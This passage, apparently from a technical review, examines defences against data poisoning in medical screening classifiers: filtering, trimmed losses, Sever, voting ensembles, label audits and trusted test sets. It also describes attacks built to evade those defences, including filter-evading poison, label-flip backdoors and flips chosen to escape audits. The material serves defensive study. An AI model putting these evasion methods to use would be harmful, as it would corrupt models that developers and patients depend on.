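Suya and colleagues combined the first two on the Enron emails at a relative budget of 3%. The best attack raised the SVM's error to 28.8% with the filter and 34.8% without it. On clean data, the filter raised the error from 2.9% to 3.2%. The filter had cut the projected width to roughly a tenth of its original value, so its small benefit against the attack is disappointing. The benefit may have been small because the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18.

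A filter that removes unusual records can miss harmful ones. The two attacks on the screening programme each added 300 poison records to 9,700 clean ones. A filter that discards the 5% of each class farthest from the class average would remove all 300 records from one attack, which have a score of 6 and the label "no disease". But it would keep all 300 from the other, which have a score of 1.4 and the label "disease", because 1.4 is close to the average score of sick people, about 2. The cut-off would still drop to 1.4, and the clean risk would still rise to 10.0%.

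None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past their filters, so they designed attacks that did. An attacker can put many poison examples in almost the same place, so that each has plenty of near neighbours, or search only among examples that the filter would accept. The attacker can also aim for a bad classifier that fits the poison well, so that the poison has a low loss after training. With a 3% relative budget, these attacks raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% despite the filters. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence, which few real attackers would.

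An attacker can also shift the averages that a filter relies on, as in the attack on MNIST 1–7 with a 30% budget. At relative budgets of up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish using averages estimated from poisoned data. A hospital with some trusted records could use those to set the filter instead. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies this arrangement, in which the attacker knows the filter's rule but cannot change it. If the learner updates after each example and the threshold is tight enough, the attacker cannot produce some target classifiers, however many examples they submit.

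A tight threshold can remove patients with rare forms of a disease from the training data. Steinhardt and colleagues derive their certificates by assuming that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model, but those outliers may matter a great deal to a clinic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sick patients have a rare form of the disease and average a score of −1 instead of 2. Discarding the 5% of sick patients farthest from their average removes about 16 of those 20, but only about 34 of the other 980. The classifier might have learned to recognise the rare form from other test results, but filtering leaves it only about four examples.

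### Capping or trimming the loss

In an earlier example, one record with a very high score M and the label "no disease" outweighed 50 sick patients. Capping the hinge loss at 2 would have prevented this. The correct line, f(x) = x, would have a total loss of 2 instead of 1 + M, while calling everyone healthy would still have a total loss of 100. Any cap B also restores the comparison bound, so poison can raise the capped clean loss by at most rB. However, a capped loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

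A trimmed loss ignores the worst-fitting examples altogether. If the learner knows that about n of its examples are clean, it looks for the classifier f and the set S of n examples that minimise

the sum of ℓ(f) over the examples in S.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes a popular defence called Trim. Trim fits a model to some of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those and repeats until nothing changes.

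A classifier that exactly minimises the hinge loss has a good guarantee. Let L₀ be the average loss that a classifier trained only on the clean examples has on those examples, and suppose the attacker has added rn poison examples.

1. The n clean examples are one possible choice of S, so the smallest trimmed loss is at most nL₀.
2. There are only rn examples outside S, so S leaves out at most rn clean ones.
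3. Every wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trimmed classifier makes at most nL₀ errors on the clean examples in S. It makes at most rn errors on those left out.

The error rate on the clean examples is therefore at most L₀ + r. Without trimming, the bound was L₀ + r(1 + W), where W is the projected width. Trimming removes the W term, so extreme examples no longer have extra influence.

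Trim may not find that minimum. Suppose M is 200 and the search starts from the SVM fitted to all 101 records, which classifies everyone as healthy. The poison record has a loss of zero and each sick patient's record has a loss of 2, so Trim discards a sick patient's record. The refitted SVM still classifies everyone as healthy, and the search stops.

Trimming can also do harm when nobody has poisoned the data. In the screening programme, the 5% of records with the highest logistic loss include about 42 of every 100 sick people and 8 of every 900 healthy ones. Discarding these records makes the disease look much rarer than it is. Trimming 5% of each class separately would avoid most of this, but the learner would still lose the patients whose disease is hardest to recognise.

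Koh and colleagues found that using a stronger penalty on large weights to limit each example's influence can make an SVM easier to poison, because a more constrained model is less able to fit the poisoned examples without changing its other answers.

### Robust averages of the gradient

When training ends, the gradients of all the examples average to zero. Poison moves the model if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, and both properties show up in the data. If poison displaces a share ε of the gradients by D in one direction, it shifts the average by εD and adds about εD² to the variance in that direction. When the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ², the poison becomes detectable once εD² is well above σ². Undetected poison can therefore shift the average by only about σ√ε, which is 0.1σ for a 1% share.

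Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Calculate each example's gradient at the solution and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its component in that direction.
5. If the total score is too high, remove high-scoring examples and return to the first step.

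"Sever: A Robust Meta-Algorithm for Stochastic Optimization" assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and at every parameter setting, and that there is enough data for their average to be accurate. It proves that, when a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, with probability at least 90% Sever stops where the size of the true clean gradient is at most a constant multiple of σ√ε, plus a term for inexact training. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. If the loss is also strongly convex, the excess clean loss is at most proportional to εσ². The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, because a small gradient does not imply a good model.

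On Enron with 1% poison, the worst attack raised the error from 3% on clean data to 7.3% with Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with other defences. With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks got past Sever, and one raised the error to 13.5%. The SVM had classified some of the poisoned examples correctly, so they had no gradient until Sever removed the others. A third round of removal brought the error below 7.5% for all six attacks. The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because they used a simpler version of Sever that removes a fixed fraction of the data in each round.

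Lu and colleagues tested the Sever defence against the gradient cancelling attack on MNIST. At a relative budget of 3%, logistic regression lost 22.8 points of accuracy without Sever (23.0 in their main results) and 12.8 with it. At 10%, Sever reduced the loss only from 63.8 to 59.8 points. Keeping pixel values within the valid range helped more, reducing the losses to 11.3 and 26.8 points. Combining the range limit with Sever reduced them to 9.7 and 25.5. Hospitals should probably check that values are physically possible before they try more complex defences.

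Sever's assumption about variance raises the same problem for medicine as filtering does. Patients with an unusual disease can have large gradients that all point the same way, because the model fits them badly for a shared reason, and Sever's calculation cannot distinguish these patients from poisoned data.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a guarantee for each prediction. Their method assigns every training example to one of k parts using a fixed function of the example, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. Adding or removing an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

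Suppose 900 of 1,200 models classify an image as a 7 and 200 classify it as a 1. Adding or removing one training image changes at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 700 by at most two. The attacker must therefore add or remove at least 350 training images to change the answer. In general, the certified number of changes is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. This guarantee holds for any attack and requires only that training on a given part of the data always produces the same model. A hospital can calculate the number from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made no more changes than that, the clean data would have given the same answer.

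The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still having a correct, certified answer.

| Data | Number of models | Training images per model | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
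| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |

With 3,000 models, the method tolerates changes equal to 0.85% of the MNIST training set, but it is nearly six points less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network, which is right about 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it tolerates nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images and is 25 points less accurate than a ResNet-18, which reaches about 95%. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

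Voting, which provides the guarantee, can reduce accuracy more than a known attack does. Lu and colleagues tested votes by 1,200 models against gradient cancelling with a relative budget of 0.8%. Under attack, voting raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 84.1% to 86.7% but lowered that of a three-layer network from 95.8% to 93.4%. The attack hadn't been designed to defeat voting, though, and the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

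If an attacker can change only labels, the models can share features learned from all the images and divide only the labels among themselves. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images. It seems the most promising version for hospitals that store their images more securely than their diagnoses.

Voting works poorly for rare conditions. If a hospital has 20 records of a condition and trains 50 models on separate parts of its records, at least 30 of the models will have no examples of that condition. Those models will outvote the rest unless the condition resembles a more common one. The median certificate is also a poor guide to the protection these patients get, because the votes on their cases are likely to be among the closest.

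*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several models, whose training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, both methods are optimal up to a constant factor if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

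*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to language models and certifies an agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Training takes little extra computation, but generating text takes much more. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests that future methods might also combine voting with its parameter limits.

### Auditing the labels

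An audit looks for labels that don't match their inputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested audits against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels and leaves every training image unchanged. Flipping 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks carrying the attack's trigger as deer.

One audit checks whether an image's nearest neighbours have the same label. The result depends on which features define "nearest". When the attack made the network classify dogs as cats, the audit's AUROC for picking out flipped labels was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, barely better than guessing, because those features placed mislabelled images near others with the same label. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never been trained on the labels, and 0.995 with features from the same kind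 of network trained on clean labels.

The best audit compared each image's DINOv2 features with each class's average. For trucks and deer, deleting the 2,981 most suspicious of the 50,000 images cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%. SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned network's own features, cut the success rate to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images. For three other pairs, whose classes resemble each other more closely, about a quarter of triggered images still got the attacker's label after the audit.

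Better detection did not always produce a safer model. For dogs and cats, the existing method Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the best audit (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 26% after the audit. AUROC measures the ranking of all the examples, but only the top-ranked ones are deleted before retraining.

Dey and Islam also let the attacker choose flips that would score as unsuspicious. The best audit then found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the nearest-neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same flips. The nearest-neighbour audit was also much harder to evade, since the attacker could place only five flips below its threshold, compared with 579 for the best audit.

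It's unclear how much of this carries over to medicine. DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam caution that its features may not group medical scans in a useful way. They tested one dataset and one network design. Deletion also discards good data. Only 1,500 labels were wrong, so at least 1,481 of the 2,981 deleted truck-and-deer images had correct labels. A hospital could ask a doctor to reread the suspicious images instead, which would keep the genuine rare cases and correct the false labels.

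### Why a contaminated validation set misleads

Developers usually hold back part of their data to check the finished classifier. If that part contains the same share of poison as the rest, the measured error of a classifier h estimates

(1 − ε)R(h) + εR_Q(h),

where R_Q(h) is its error rate on the poison examples. This is the poisoned loss again, in its 0-1 form, rather than the clean risk, so a larger validation set would not help.

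When the poison is the 300 records with a score of 6 and the label "no disease", the poisoned classifier misses practically every sick person but matches the label on every poisoned record. Its error on a validation set with 3% poison is therefore 9.7%. The original cut-off gets every poisoned record wrong, and its error on the same set is 9.8%. A developer comparing these errors would pick the poisoned classifier, even though its clean risk is 10.0% and the original cut-off's is 7.0%.

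Sensitivity measured on contaminated validation data can still be about right. If an attacker removes the "disease" label from a random 30% of cases, the patients who keep it are a random sample of the sick. If the attacker removes the label from every case in one group of patients, the validation set has no labelled cases from which to measure sensitivity in that group. With a backdoor, validation records that carry the trigger also carry the attacker's label, so the classifier's wrong answers on those records count as correct.

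### What a small trusted test set can detect

The cases in a trusted test set must represent the patients the classifier will serve, and the attacker must have had no way to change the diagnoses. For example, independent doctors could confirm the diagnoses and store them where the people who prepare the training data cannot access them.

In the cost-weighted screening programme, hiding 30% of the cases lowered sensitivity from 84% to 79%. Suppose the hospital knows that sensitivity should be 84%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 79%. The usual approximation for the number of positive cases is

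n = [(1.645·√(0.84 × 0.16) + 0.842·√(0.79 × 0.21)) / 0.05]² ≈ 358.

At a prevalence of 10%, the hospital has to test about 3,580 people to find 358 cases. For a 90% chance of noticing, it needs about 507 cases. If it has to estimate the original sensitivity from a separate group of patients, it needs about 745 cases in each group.

Comparing the classifier with an older, trusted one on the same patients is far more efficient. Raising a cut-off can only turn positive answers into negative ones, so every sick patient on whom the two classifiers disagree is a newly missed case. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that five changes would all be newly missed cases is about 3%. If the answer changes for 5% of sick patients, testing about 135 of them gives an 80% chance of seeing at least five changes. The advantage shrinks if retraining also changes answers for reasons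 unrelated to poisoning.

A test can detect a large failure with few cases. When an attacker hid 75% of the cases in one small group, sensitivity in that group fell from 84% to 54%. A test on 16 cases from the group has about an 80% chance of revealing this drop. But if the group makes up 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 16,000 people to include that many of its cases, so the hospital should collect them deliberately. The hospital also has to identify the group in advance, and testing many groups produces more false alarms unless each test is stricter.

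Even a large clean test set won't reveal a backdoor, because none of its inputs contain the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a classifier's outputs with those of earlier versions and other vendors' products, and having radiologists review the disagreements. This comparison needs no labels and could flag a patient whose scan happened to contain a trigger, but it fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned data. Abtahi and colleagues describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.
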